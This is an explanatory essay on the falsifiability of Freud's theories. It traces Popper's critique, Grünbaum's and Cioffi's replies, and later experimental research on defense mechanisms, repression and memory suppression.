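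Adding an assumption to save a theory can be reasonable if the assumption can be tested. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws seemed to require. They kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. From this they could work out where to look, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune there. If they had found nothing, they would have had a failed prediction as well as the original discrepancy. Popper contrasted this with Marxists who blamed the survival of capitalism on counter-revolutionaries without saying which actions had preserved it or what to expect next.

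Popper accused the Marxists of rescuing their theory after Marx's predictions failed. He put Freud's and Adler's theories in a different class because he thought they had never been testable. The distinction makes some sense, since a theory that rules nothing out never needs rescuing. If Freud did have to explain away contrary evidence, then some part of his theory must have ruled something out, at least until he explained the evidence away.

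His theory of dreams looks like such a part. In *The Interpretation of Dreams*, Freud (1900) claimed that every dream fulfills a wish, which seems to rule out unpleasant dreams. He cited Sarah Weed and Florence Hallam, who had kept count of their own dreams and found 58% disagreeable and under 29% positively pleasant. He replied that his claim was about the hidden thoughts behind a dream, and that an unpleasant dream couldn't count against it until the dream had been interpreted.

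Freud reported that his patients all argued with him about this and brought him dreams as counterexamples. The day after he explained the theory to one woman, whom he called the most intelligent of all his dreamers, she told him a dream in which she was traveling with her mother-in-law to the place where they would spend the summer together. Freud knew this was the opposite of what she wanted, because she had violently opposed spending the summer near her mother-in-law and had just rented a house far away to avoid it.

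Freud reasoned that the dream showed him to be wrong, that she wished him to be wrong, and that the dream therefore fulfilled her wish. He had also recently inferred that an important event must have happened at a certain time in her life, which she denied because she couldn't remember it. He thought her wish that he be wrong about dreams stood for a more serious wish that this event had never happened. He said they soon found he had been right about the event, but he gave no details that would let a reader check.

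Freud treated a friend's dream in the same way, with less evidence. The friend, a lawyer who had been at school with him for eight years, heard Freud lecture on wish fulfillment, went home, and dreamed that he had lost all his cases. Freud told him that nobody can win every case. Privately, Freud reflected that he had been top of the class for all eight years while his friend was somewhere in the middle, so the friend might well have wanted to see him make a fool of himself for once. Freud admitted that he reached this interpretation without any analysis.

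Freud called these counter-wish dreams and traced them to two motives. Some people want Freud to be wrong, and some get masochistic satisfaction from being humiliated. Hardly any dream could count against the theory if it can be explained by a disguised wish, a wish to refute Freud or a wish to suffer. Weed and Hallam could not have been trying to refute a book that Freud hadn't published yet, but he could still use the other two explanations for their dreams.

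One of Freud's additions did yield a prediction. He said he could be fairly certain of provoking a counter-wish dream by explaining the wish theory to a patient who was resisting treatment, and he expected many of his readers to have such dreams too. In a later footnote, he said that people who attended his lectures had repeatedly reported them. Someone could test the prediction by comparing the dreams of people who had heard the theory with those of people who hadn't, but this would not be a very good test of the theory itself. A skeptic would expect much the same result, because people who have just heard that every dream fulfills a wish are likely to notice the ones that don't seem to, and to mention them to the person who said it.

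### Confirmations that were bound to come

Popper's remaining objection was to the evidence that analysts collected. He wrote that clinical observations, like all observations, are interpretations in the light of some theory, and so tend to seem to support that theory. He thought an observation could really support a theory only if people had agreed beforehand on what result would refute it. He also worried that analysts influence what they observe, since a patient who knows what the analyst expects may produce it. Popper called this the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek story in which an oracle's prophecy set off the events that led Oedipus to kill his father. He was surprised to find Freud conceding that an analyst's suggestions might be the source of most of the dreams useful in treatment, while denying that this made the results less reliable.

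*Was Freud a Pseudoscientist?*, an extract on Butterflies and Wheels from an essay by the philosopher Frank Cioffi, argues that Popper's story about Adler is really about this complaint. Adler explained away a case that seemed not to fit, but Popper mocked him for then counting it as further support.

Cioffi illustrates the difference with an anecdote about J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI. When Hoover had someone's telephone tapped, he supposedly decided in advance to call the person a "subversive" if the agents heard something incriminating and a "cunning subversive" if they didn't. Hoover's mistake was to treat the lack of incriminating talk as proof of guilt. Cioffi accepts that it didn't clear the suspect either, who might really have been careful. Similarly, an analyst who can explain away a troublesome case can say that the theory has survived it, but not that the case confirms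 the theory.

### "Heads I win, tails you lose"

In *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud (1937) described an accusation much like the one about Hoover. A well-known man of science had accused analysts of playing "Heads I win, tails you lose" with their patients. According to him, analysts took a patient's acceptance of an interpretation as proof that it was right, and took rejection as resistance, which they also counted as proof.

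Freud answered that analysts do not take a patient's "Yes" or "No" at face value. He was discussing "constructions", in which the analyst tells a patient about a forgotten part of childhood, for example that he had his mother to himself until a new baby arrived. A "Yes" may mean that the patient recognizes the truth, but it may also be a convenient way to end the discussion, so it counts as evidence only if new memories follow that extend the construction. Freud gave a "No" even less weight. He thought it was occasionally justified, but much more often came from resistance or showed that the construction was incomplete. A "No" is therefore compatible with the construction being right, but is no evidence for it.

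Freud relied instead on indirect signs. One was a patient saying "I should never have thought of that", which Freud took without hesitation as an admission that he was right about the patient's unconscious. Another was a slip of the tongue during a denial. Freud once suggested that the name Jauner in a patient's dreams stood for *Gauner*, a swindler. The patient objected that this seemed too far-fetched (*gewagt*), but pronounced the word *jewagt*, making the same swap of J for G. But people from Berlin commonly pronounce the word that way, so one would want to know how this patient usually talked.

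Freud also said that a wrong construction leaves the patient untouched, saying neither "Yes" nor "No". If nothing further develops, the analyst concludes that the construction was a mistake and eventually admits it. This is better than the taunt suggests. *An Intro to Freud Is Not an Intro to Contemporary Psychoanalysis* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who imagines Freud telling a patient that he hates his father. Bloom says that Freud would find support in an angry denial, in agreement, or in silence. But by Freud's own account in 1937, lasting indifference counted against the construction.

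But this leaves the analyst a lot of room for interpretation. Freud set no time limit, and allowed that a patient who doesn't react may just react later. He also held that patients with a strong sense of guilt get worse when a construction is right, so both deterioration and many new memories can count in its favor. New memories are weaker evidence than he supposed if the construction suggested them. He thought people had greatly exaggerated the danger of suggestion, and said he had never misused it in his practice. He compared the analyst to a servant in a farce who answers every question with "All will become clear in the course of future developments."

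Even if all of this worked, it would only remove mistakes about individual patients. An analyst who drops one story about a patient's childhood looks for a better one of the same kind. Popper had asked in a footnote what responses from patients would convince an analyst that psychoanalysis itself, rather than a particular diagnosis, had been refuted.

### Hook's question

The American philosopher Sidney Hook asked analysts a version of this question that should have been easier to answer: what evidence would convince them that a particular child did not have an Oedipus complex? Hook organized a conference of philosophers and psychoanalysts in New York in March 1958 and edited its papers as a book. Grotjahn (1959) reviewed the book, *Psychoanalysis, Scientific Method, and Philosophy*, for a psychoanalytic journal.

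The question is a good one because people can answer it without giving up the theory or even saying that such a child exists. But the obvious answers don't work. If a boy is hostile to his father, that looks like the complex, and if he adores his father, he may have repressed the hostility or turned it into its opposite. Von Eckardt's (1983) survey of the debate, *Adolf Grünbaum*, lists Hook among the critics who thought analysts typically would not say what would count against their theory.

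However, that fact about analysts doesn't settle what the theory implies. Von Eckardt credits the philosopher Gail Kennedy with pointing out in 1959 that people may call psychoanalysis unfalsifiable because of how its defenders behave or because of how the theory is built. A stubborn defender can refuse to say what observation would refute a testable theory, but someone else could still work it out.

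Ernest Nagel, another philosopher at Hook's conference, thought the fault was in the theory. He argued that people must be able to work out what a theory implies by logic alone, before looking at any data, and that at least some of its terms must have a fixed connection to things they can observe. He thought Freud's theory met neither requirement, and that its language was so loose that readers could hardly tell whether a consequence followed from the theory or had merely occurred to them. If Nagel was right, even an honest and willing analyst could not have answered Hook. The philosophers who later replied to Popper looked in Freud's writings for claims definite enough to show otherwise.

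## Was Popper right that nothing could refute Freud?

Adolf Grünbaum, a German-born philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, had worked mostly on space, time and the logic of testing theories. He turned to Freud in the 1970s because he thought Popper's account of science was mistaken, and psychoanalysis was Popper's favorite example. His book *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984) became the best-known philosophical reply to Popper's complaint. Grünbaum argued that evidence could refute Freud's theory, and that its main problem is a lack of good support. In an interview, Simply Charly's *Testing Freud* (2010), he called the theory "demonstrably falsifiable" and its support "remarkably weak".

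### What one example can show

The claim that nothing could refute Freud covers every consequence of his theory, but Popper supported it with one example, the two men at the water. Von Eckardt reports Grünbaum's reply that one example can't establish so broad a claim, and that Popper himself rejected generalizing from instances. Popper had also made the example up instead of taking one from Freud's writings. He couldn't think of any behavior that would contradict the theory and concluded that there was none, but he could have missed some.

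Grünbaum also doubted that Freud's theory lets an analyst suppose whatever childhood a case requires. To explain the drowning, a Freudian has to assume the man had a particular repressed wish. A physicist explaining where a ball landed also has to assume how fast it left the thrower's hand. Popper never showed that Freudians are freer with such assumptions than physicists. This is a fair point about the theory as Freud wrote it. But a physicist can measure the throw, while the evidence for a repressed wish comes mostly from the analysis, so a lot depends on how good that evidence is.

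Two philosophers at Hook's conference had tried a different reply. Wesley Salmon granted that unconscious hostility to a father is compatible with any single act, but denied that it is compatible with every pattern of behavior. John Hospers added that the theory gives a finite list of ways the Oedipus complex can show itself, so a person who shows none of them doesn't have it. If the son whose father made fun of his job never shouted, forgot a birthday, had a headache or overworked in the years that followed, this would count against hidden anger. The reply is correct, but a list that includes anger, kindness, illness and hard work leaves out very little that an ordinary son might do.

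### A woman who did not fit

Grünbaum found better evidence in Freud's own papers. Freud traced delusions of persecution to a repressed homosexual attachment and held that paranoia doesn't occur without one. The supposed persecutor should therefore, at least originally, be of the patient's own sex.

In 1915 Freud published a case that, according to its title, ran counter to this theory. A lawyer had consulted him about a client who believed that a man she was seeing had arranged for hidden people to photograph them together. While visiting the man's rooms she had heard a click, and on her way out she had passed two men on the stairs, one carrying a wrapped box. She felt persecuted by a man, and Freud could find no sign of an attachment to a woman. In a passage that Von Eckardt quotes, he reasoned that either "the theory must be given up" or the woman wasn't paranoid and had correctly described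 what had happened to her.

So Freud's theory did rule something out, and Freud knew what it was, but he handled the apparent counterexample less impressively. He asked for a second interview and learned that the woman had visited the man before. The day after that earlier visit, she had seen him talking quietly with her elderly supervisor, who reminded her of her mother, and had become convinced that he was telling the supervisor about the affair. Freud concluded that the supervisor was the original persecutor, which saved the theory.

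Freud may have been right. But he went back to look for a woman and stopped when he found one, and most people who work in an office know an older woman. To judge whether the supervisor supports the theory, we would need to know how often an analyst who searched as hard would find such a figure in the life of someone who wasn't paranoid.

Freud's other option was to decide that the woman wasn't paranoid. That would have been reasonable if someone had looked for the photographers and found them. But if he had withdrawn the diagnosis only because he couldn't find a homosexual attachment, he would have made his claim true by definition.

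Grünbaum also drew a prediction from the paranoia theory that doesn't depend on an analyst's interviewing skill. If repressed homosexuality is necessary for paranoia, then paranoia among men should become rarer as the taboo on homosexuality weakens. The prediction also assumes, for example, that people repress less when others disapprove less, and that psychiatrists keep diagnosing paranoia the same way. If it failed, a defender could blame one of these assumptions instead of the theory. But scientists nearly always test a theory together with other assumptions, as the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out before the First World War. For example, astronomers couldn't predict the path of Uranus from Newton's laws without also assuming which other planets existed.

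### Soldiers' dreams

Freud had explained away the dream about the summer with the mother-in-law. But some soldiers who came back from the First World War relived the same terrifying event in their dreams night after night, and in 1920 he accepted that these dreams were an exception to his rule that every dream fulfills a wish. In 1933 he changed the rule so that a dream is an attempt to fulfill a wish, and the attempt can fail.

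Grünbaum counted this as a falsification that Freud acknowledged, and it was a real concession. But the new rule excludes much less than the old one did, since any unpleasant dream may be a failed attempt to fulfil a wish. Freud also made the change late, because Weed and Hallam's count of disagreeable dreams was already available to him in 1900. He doesn't seem to have had a good reason for treating the soldiers' dreams as an exception and the dreams in that count as disguised wishes.

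Von Eckardt reviews several more of Grünbaum's examples. In 1895 Freud stated in print what finding would refute his account of anxiety neurosis. In 1897 he abandoned his theory that hysteria in adults came from actual sexual abuse in childhood, partly because it implied an implausibly large number of abusers. In 1909 the life history of a patient known as the Rat Man contradicted what Freud had believed about the causes of obsessional neurosis. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued from this case that Freud's work contained a rational strategy for testing parts of psychoanalysis.

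Popper was therefore wrong about Freud's theory as a whole. But these examples all concern the causes of particular disorders or dreams, and none is an observation that the structural model of id, ego and superego would rule out. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had objected that nobody had ever tested any statement about Freud's mental energy by experiment. Grünbaum answered that after the 1890s Freud rested his claim to be doing science mainly on his clinical theory. That is a good defense of the clinical theory, but Popper's charge still largely applies to the structural model.

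### Why more cases do not help

Popper thought that anyone who held the older view of science, on which evidence can build up in a theory's favor, would have to approve of psychoanalysis, because analysts had so many confirmations. Grünbaum replied that nobody since Francis Bacon, the early seventeenth-century philosopher of experiment, should have accepted such confirmations. For example, someone might claim that two weeks of heavy coffee drinking cures a cold. Even a thousand people who drank the coffee and recovered wouldn't support the claim, because colds go away on their own. Supporting it would require a comparison with people who drank no coffee.

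Grünbaum held that Freud's evidence fails this standard for reasons beyond the missing comparison. It consists mostly of what patients say in treatment, such as their associations, memories and eventual agreement with the analyst. They say these things to someone who already believes the theory and whose approval they often want. *The Epistemic Predicament of a Pseudoscience*, a paper by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Filip Buekens, quotes the psychoanalyst Judd Marmor's observation in 1962 that the patients of each school produce "precisely those data that support the theories" of their analysts. Freudians found Oedipus complexes and Adlerians found feelings of inferiority. Patients' choice of analysts who suit them seems unlikely to explain such a close match.

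Freud saw the problem. In lectures published in 1917, he had an imaginary listener ask whether his discoveries were only the result of suggestion. Analysts relied on transference, the strong feelings patients develop toward them, and Freud conceded that these feelings make patients easier to influence. He wrote that "what is advantageous to our therapy is damaging to our researches".

### The Tally Argument

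Freud answered that an analyst can easily talk a patient into a false theory, but that this affects only the patient's intelligence and leaves the illness as it was. The patient will overcome the illness only if what the analyst says will "tally with what is real in him". Grünbaum named the reasoning after this phrase and set it out roughly as follows:

1. Only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of their neuroses.
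2. Patients cannot overcome their neuroses without that insight.
3. This patient has overcome a neurosis in analysis.
4. Therefore the analyst's interpretations of its causes were correct.

Grünbaum thought this was a brilliant strategy, and the conclusion does follow. If it worked, it would turn every cure into evidence that suggestion could not have produced. The odds formula from Popper's complaint shows how much the argument needs. A recovery changes the odds that the interpretations were correct by the factor

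$$\frac{P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{correct interpretations})}{P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{mistaken interpretations})}$$

Freud's premises make the denominator of this fraction zero, so a single recovery would prove the interpretations correct. If instead, to use invented numbers, 70% of patients recovered after correct interpretations and 65% after mistaken ones, the fraction would be only about 1.08. Someone who began by thinking the interpretations equally likely to be right or wrong would, after one recovery, be about 52% confident that they were right.

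The argument fails because its claim that patients can't recover without insight is false. Some neuroses clear up without treatment, as Freud conceded. The London psychologist Hans Eysenck had argued since 1952 that no adequate study showed analysts' patients doing better than untreated people. Other therapies also help patients without giving them Freud's explanations. Grünbaum read the studies available around 1980 as showing that many kinds of psychotherapy worked better than no treatment, and that psychoanalysis worked no better than its rivals.

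Even if patients did improve more with analysis than with no treatment, insight might not be the reason. They may improve because someone listens to them, or because they and the analyst both expect the treatment to work. Grünbaum called a treatment an inadvertent placebo if the ingredients that the therapist credits do nothing for the disorder, even though the therapist and the patient sincerely believe in them.

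Grünbaum thought that recovered patients could not reliably report what had helped them. He relied on a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which found that when people explain what caused their own reactions, they mostly draw on theories from their culture instead of observing the cause. Patients who have just spent several years in analysis already have such a theory to draw on.

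Grünbaum also argued that Freud's reasoning would have been flawed even if the clinical observations had been sound. For example, Freud believed that people forget painful things because they are painful. In his 1998 lecture *A century of psychoanalysis*, Grünbaum pointed out that Freud also admitted how often people can't get rid of distressing memories. Something besides painfulness must therefore determine which memories people lose, and Freud never adequately explained what. Even if an analyst recorded a thousand forgotten painful memories without influencing the patients, the analyst still wouldn't know whether the pain had caused the forgetting.

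### Did Freud rely on cures?

Some critics deny that Freud needed the Tally Argument. *The “Tally Argument” and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* (1990) argues that Freud was not logically committed to such an extreme claim, and that Grünbaum's account of him is historically wrong.

The 1917 passage supports Grünbaum to some extent, because Freud wrote that the patient's conflicts will "only" be solved if the interpretations are right. But Freud could have held that symptoms can disappear while the conflict remains, in which case neither spontaneous recovery nor rival therapies would refute him. He would then have needed a way to tell that a conflict was solved other than by the patient feeling better. The analyst would presumably have been the judge, which would bring back the problem of suggestion.

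Freud's later writing fits Grünbaum's reading less well. In *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud looked for new memories and slips of the tongue as signs that a construction was right, and he allowed that some patients get worse when it is. He would hardly have said that if he used cures to test interpretations. When Simply Charly suggested to Grünbaum that he had exaggerated Freud's reliance on cures, Grünbaum answered that his books also dealt at length with dreams, mental disorders and religion. He quoted Freud's remark from 1927 that he only wanted to be sure "the therapy will not destroy the science". The quotation seems to help the critics more than Grünbaum, since it shows that Freud wanted the theory to stand apart from the treatment.

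Frank Cioffi, the philosopher who told the story about Hoover's telephone taps, thought the argument hopeless whether or not Freud used it. In the essay on Butterflies and Wheels, he wrote that successful therapy can no more test Freud's claims about childhood than the cures at Lourdes can test the doctrine of the Immaculate Conception. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Freud did propose that a correct interpretation helps cause recovery. But unless someone can check that link separately, we can't use a patient's recovery to test claims about their childhood.

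John Greenwood, another philosopher, read the argument differently. In *Freud's ‘Tally’ Argument, Placebo Control Treatments, and the Evaluation of Psychotherapy*, he took Freud's risky claim to be about why analysis works, not whether it works. The claim that insight is what cures people has consequences that researchers could look for, although Freud never established that they hold. Greenwood also defended a qualified version of Popper's critique. Grünbaum (1996), in *Empirical Evaluations of Theoretical Explanations of Psychotherapeutic Efficacy*, dismissed that defense as an anachronism, saying that psychotherapy researchers already distinguished whether a treatment works from why it works.

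Part of Popper's complaint still holds after Grünbaum's criticism. Popper said that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a test the theory could have failed. Freud reported his successes without running such a test. His claim about insight could have failed one, for instance if patients had recovered equally well after interpretations that their analysts knew to be wrong.

### Cioffi's diagnosis

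Cioffi agreed with Grünbaum that much of Freud's theory is testable, but denied that this clears Freud of pseudoscience. Astrologers claim that people born under different signs have different characters. That claim is testable, and people have declared it false, yet astrology is most people's standard example of a pseudoscience.

Cioffi also didn't think it was enough that Freud sometimes changed his mind. It mattered whether new observations caused the change, and whether Freud ever revised the claims he was accused of holding dogmatically, such as the Oedipus complex. The soldiers' dreams are evidence of the first but not of the second.

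Cioffi objected that Freud reported having tested his claims when he had not. In the case history of the patient he called Dora, Freud wrote that sexuality is the key to the neuroses, "for I never find it otherwise". But he gave no clear account of what an exception would have looked like, so readers can't tell whether he searched and found none or could not have recognized one. He was still confident in 1933, when he wrote that "applications of analysis are always confirmations of it as well", as quoted by Buekens and Boudry in *Freud’s unintended institutional facts*.

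In 1970 Cioffi listed some of the ways Freud avoided refutation, which Von Eckardt summarizes. Freud would state a claim narrowly, then read it more broadly once contrary evidence appeared. He would also invite people to check his claims by observing children or looking into the sexual lives of neurotics, then insist that only material from an analysis could count when the results looked unfavorable. Cioffi called an inquiry pseudoscientific if its methods serve to keep contrary evidence from turning up, even when the people using them have also deceived themselves.

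His later argument focuses more on individual interpretations. Popper's favorite example of a testable claim was "All swans are white", which one black swan refutes. In an interview with Simply Charly, Cioffi imagined someone who says that all swans are rainbow-colored but concedes that some are white. We would still want to know whether he had ever seen a rainbow-colored one. Similarly, an analyst can give up the claim that every neurosis contains an Oedipus complex without having shown that any neurosis does.

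Cioffi's example was the Rat Man, who couldn't stop imagining his father undergoing a torture in which rats bore into the victim's body. Freud traced this to a childhood belief that men can give birth through the rectum. Cioffi pointed out that an army captain had described the torture to the patient the day before the thought first appeared, and saw no need to invoke the childhood belief. The captain's story doesn't explain why the thought stayed with the patient or why it was about the patient's father, but those gaps aren't evidence for Freud's explanation.

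Grünbaum complained that Cioffi attacked straw men, since Grünbaum had never said that being falsifiable makes a claim scientific. Even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese is falsifiable. Grünbaum avoided the word "pseudoscience" because philosophers had failed to define it clearly, and asked only whether good evidence supports the theory. He also told Cioffi that Freud's honesty made no difference, because outsiders could test the theory even if every analyst lied.

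Cioffi replied that outsiders need a reason to go to the trouble. People took Freud's theory seriously because he and his followers said they had repeatedly seen it confirmed, and if nobody can trust those reports, the theory is one guess among many. The two positions are compatible, since Freud's claims could be true even if he was dishonest, though outsiders would then have less reason to be persuaded by his case histories.

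### Protections inside the theory

Grünbaum thought that one can tell a theory apart from the habits of the people who defend it. Cioffi doubted this in Freud's case, because there is no agreed statement of the theory that would show which later additions change it and which merely explain it. Boudry sides with Cioffi. Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, a doctoral thesis at Ghent University, distinguishes two ways of shielding a belief from criticism. An immunizing strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside the theory. An epistemic defense mechanism is a feature of the theory itself that has the same effect. (The name has nothing to do with the ego's defense mechanisms, although in Freud's case they overlap.)

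Resistance is the clearest example of a protection against refutation that is built into the theory. If the unconscious hides itself, we should expect people to reject true accounts of what is in it. An analyst who attributes a critic's objections to resistance is therefore applying the theory correctly. *The Epistemic Predicament of a Pseudoscience* argues that for this reason nobody can separate Freud's theory from the excuses made for it.

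The same paper finds that the theory's conflicting parts and shifting terms also protect it from refutation. Freud held that neurosis comes from repressed perverse desires, but some neurotics acted on such desires openly. Freud said that their symptoms expressed a repressed aversion to what they were doing, so symptoms could come from either the desire or the aversion to it. He also used "libido" in two ways. When he explained why people repress it, he meant sexual desire in the ordinary sense, which a person might find shameful. When he claimed to find it behind every symptom, he could mean love and affection in general, which nearly everyone has.

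According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science*, protections of this kind are what set pseudoscience apart from most other mistaken beliefs. They don't show that Freud was wrong, since a mind could contain something that hides from inquiry. But people also reject false accounts of themselves, so a critic's or a patient's denial is little evidence either way.

Boudry and Buekens go too far if they mean that no one can separate Freud's claims from the excuses. Freud himself did it in his 1915 paper, where he stated what the paranoia theory required and accepted that he might have to give it up.

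### Three questions for a theory of mind

The dispute raises three separate questions about any theory of mind, and a theory may do well on one and badly on another.

People can tell whether Freud's theory rules anything out by reading it, before they look at any data, and they should check each claim separately. His claim about paranoia rules out a paranoid patient with no homosexual attachment. His division of the mind into id, ego and superego rules out very little unless someone says how strong each part is.

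Evidence is independent of a theory if people who reject the theory would record the same observations, and if those who collected the observations could not have produced them by suggestion. Eddington's photographs met this standard, since believing Einstein's theory could not change where the stars appeared on the plates. A patient's childhood memory does not meet it if the memory first surfaces after the analyst has described it. Astrology does better than psychoanalysis by this standard, because anyone can check a person's birth date.

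To judge whether the theory's defenders accept counterevidence, one has to look at what they did when the evidence went against them. This is easier if they said in advance which result would count against the theory. One should also compare what they believed before and after, because people can admit a mistake and replace the old claim with one that is harder to test. Freud gave up the rule that every dream fulfills a wish, but hardly any dream could count against the rule he put in its place.

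## What happened when Freud's claims were tested?

Grünbaum wanted evidence about Freud's claims from outside the consulting room. By the 1990s psychologists had a good deal of it, much of it from researchers with little interest in Freud. They tested individual claims rather than the whole theory, and restated each one so that an experiment could contradict it. The restatements matter as much as the results, because a successful experiment supports only the restated claim.

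### Seven defenses

In 1998 the social psychologists Roy Baumeister, Karen Dale and Kristin Sommer reviewed the evidence for seven of Freud's defense mechanisms. In Freud's theory the ego defends itself against sexual and aggressive wishes, but they looked at how ordinary people protect their self-esteem when something suggests that they are stupid, prejudiced or unpopular. Experimenters can easily create this kind of threat, for example by giving someone a bad test score, but they can't create a repressed wish.

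| Defense | What the reviewers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction formation | People accused of a bad trait behave in the opposite way | Well supported |
| Isolation | People keep a bad experience from connecting with their other thoughts | Well supported |
| Denial | People dismiss bad news about themselves, for example by faulting the test | Well supported |
| Projection | People see in others the faults they don't want to see in themselves | It happens, but perhaps only as a side effect |
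| Undoing | People imagine how a bad event might have gone differently | Common, but it doesn't protect them |
| Displacement | People move an impulse such as anger from one target to another | Poorly supported |
| Sublimation | People redirect an unacceptable impulse into approved work | No evidence |

Some of these restatements differ greatly from Freud's ideas. Freud used "undoing" to mean something like a ritual that magically cancels an act, such as an obsessional patient's repeated washing. In the restatement, it includes wishing you had taken a different road home.

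In 1973 Donald Dutton and R. A. Lake ran one of the better experiments on reaction formation. They showed slides to white students who considered themselves unprejudiced and gave them false readings of their bodily arousal. Some students' readings suggested that they were reacting badly to scenes of black and white people together. Afterwards a black or white panhandler asked each student for money. Students whose readings had suggested a bad reaction gave more to the black panhandler than other students did, but not more to the white one.

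The example of the son at dinner with his father lacked this kind of prediction. The experimenters chose one row of the table in advance, and the comparison group showed what students would have done without the threat. But the worrying readings were assigned at random, so the two groups should have been about equally prejudiced. The difference in their behavior came from the accusation, which the students knew about, whereas Freud's reaction formation starts from a real wish that the person is unaware of.

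Dutton and Lake could show a cause, but their experiment involved no hidden wish. *The Scientific Legacy of Sigmund Freud* (Westen, 1998) cites a study that comes closer to finding one. Henry Adams and colleagues showed sexually explicit videos to men while a gauge measured their erections. Men whose questionnaire answers were hostile to homosexuality became aroused by videos of sex between men, and the comparison group did not. Westen thinks the simplest explanation is that the hostile men were defending against their own feelings, but mentions that anxiety or surprise might also cause arousal. Even if the study may have found a hidden attraction, it can't show that the attraction caused the hostility, because nobody can assign men at random to have one.

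Displacement did worse. Brad Bushman and Baumeister (1998) had students write an essay, which a supposed fellow student then either praised or insulted. Each student next played a reaction-time game in which the winner of a round could blast the loser with noise at a volume they chose. Some played against the person who had judged their essay, and others against someone uninvolved. Insulted students who scored high on narcissism were especially aggressive toward the person who had insulted them. Aggression toward the uninvolved player was generally low, so the study gives little support to the idea that the son would take his anger out on the waiter.

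In 2000 Amy Marcus-Newhall and colleagues pooled the experiments on displaced aggression and found an average effect of about half a standard deviation, so the 1998 verdict was probably too harsh. But the effect may arise because people stay irritable after a provocation and are nastier to whoever comes next. On Freud's account, the anger moves from the father to the waiter, so the son should have less of it left for his father. Irritability alone doesn't predict that decrease, so an experiment would need to measure anger at the original target to support Freud in particular.

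Westen describes a series of studies on projection in which Leonard Newman, Kimberly Duff and Baumeister found that people who avoid thinking about a fault of their own become watchful for it, so it is on their minds when they judge somebody else. On this account, projection, or seeing the fault in others, is a by-product of trying not to think about it, and needn't make the person feel any better.

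### Sixty years of looking for repression

Repression was not among the seven. In 1990, the psychologist David Holmes reviewed about sixty years of laboratory work on it. He took repression to mean that people selectively and unintentionally forget what causes them pain, and that the memory survives and can return once the threat has gone.

Earlier experimenters thought they had observed repression and its reversal. People who had learned some words and then failed humiliatingly at a task remembered fewer of the words, and their memory recovered when they heard that the failure was a sham. In 1972 Holmes repeated the procedure, but after people had learned the words, he gave each person disturbing, flattering or neutral results from a supposed personality test. The disturbed and flattered groups both remembered less than the neutral group, and both recovered after Holmes explained the deception.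 People have no reason to repress flattering results, so the likelier explanation is that striking news of any kind distracts them.

Holmes concluded in his review that "there is no controlled laboratory evidence supporting the concept of repression". A defender can object that a bad result on a sham test is far milder than anything Freud had in mind, and that no ethical experimenter could inflict much worse. That is a fair reason not to treat the review as a refutation, but it isn't evidence for repression. Gleaves (1996), in *Evidence for "Repression"*, complained that people had cited Holmes out of context as evidence against recovered memories of childhood sexual abuse, a question his review of laboratory studies couldn't settle. The dispute over such memories has continued. In *Belief in Unconscious Repressed Memory Persists*, Otgaar and colleagues reply to a critic who thought that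 few scholars still refer to unconscious repression, and maintain that it is still an issue in clinics, courts and research.

### Forgetting on purpose

Eleven years after Holmes's review, a new experiment seemed to renew the case for repression. *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control* (Anderson and Green, 2001) introduced the think/no-think task. People learn pairs of words, such as "cage" and "banana". They then see the first word of most pairs many times, and for each one they have to either recall its partner or keep the partner from coming to mind. The remaining pairs don't appear in this phase and serve as a baseline. In a surprise test at the end, people remember the suppressed words less well than the baseline words.

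Anderson and Green found that the forgetting grew with the number of times people had avoided a word, and that rewarding accurate recall didn't remove it. They suggested that the process might be a "viable model for repression". Researchers also test people with a new cue, such as "monkey-b_____" for "banana", an example given in *The impact of retrieval suppression on conceptual implicit memory*. If people do badly here too, the memory of "banana" itself seems to have weakened, as well as its link to "cage".

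Other laboratories didn't always find the effect. In *Suppression-induced forgetting*, Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues ran a preregistered replication, recording their predictions and planned analysis before they collected the data, and found no forgetting. They ran it online, which may have mattered because they couldn't see whether participants were trying to suppress the words.

The combined evidence suggests that suppressing a memory makes it slightly harder to recall. *Forgetting as a Consequence of Retrieval Suppression*, a meta-analysis of 500 effects from 120 studies, estimates the effect at between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations. When people were tested with the original cues, suppression lowered recall by about 6%, or roughly one extra word forgotten for every sixteen suppressed. The results varied a lot between studies, and the effect was larger for personal memories and worries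 about the future than for words or pictures. Wolsink and colleagues (2026) describe the effects as usually small and occasionally null. They wondered whether scoring each word as remembered or forgotten was too crude, so they tested whether people take longer to recall words they had suppressed.

Even a large effect in these experiments would not have demonstrated repression as Freud described it. The participants follow an instruction and know what they are keeping out of mind, while Freud's patients didn't know that they were resisting anything, although his earliest papers do describe some patients as forgetting intentionally. The new-cue test is also meant to show that suppression weakens a memory, whereas Freud held that a repressed wish keeps its strength.

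A different kind of experiment fits that part of Freud better. Daniel Wegner asked people not to think about a white bear and found that they kept the thought active by monitoring themselves for it. Westen reports a version in which people suppressed an exciting thought about sex. They stayed as physically aroused as people who were deliberately thinking it, and became aroused again when the thought came back. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, a review of this method and the think/no-think task, finds that the two lead to contradictory conclusions about whether suppression works. A Freudian could cite the think/no-think task to show that people can suppress a memory and the white bear experiment to show that suppressed thoughts can return, but would need to say beforehand when to expect each result.

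*Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* (2020), a meta-analysis of 96 effects, found that healthy people are more likely to forget memories they try to suppress, and that this works less well for people with psychological disorders. Here too, Freud could have accepted either result, because he thought that neurotics were repressing something, which the second finding seems to count against, but also that neurotic symptoms appear when repression fails.

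### What Westen thought had survived

Drew Westen, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, argued in 1998 that critics were attacking the Freud of the 1920s and ignoring what his successors believed. Westen set out five propositions that these successors shared. The first is that much of mental life is unconscious, including feelings and motives. The second is that mental processes run in parallel, so people can have conflicting feelings about the same person and often end up with a compromise. The third is that lasting patterns of personality begin to form in childhood. The fourth is that people's ideas of themselves and others guide their relationships. The fifth is that growing up involves moving from dependence to a mature interdependence, as well as learning to control sex and aggression.

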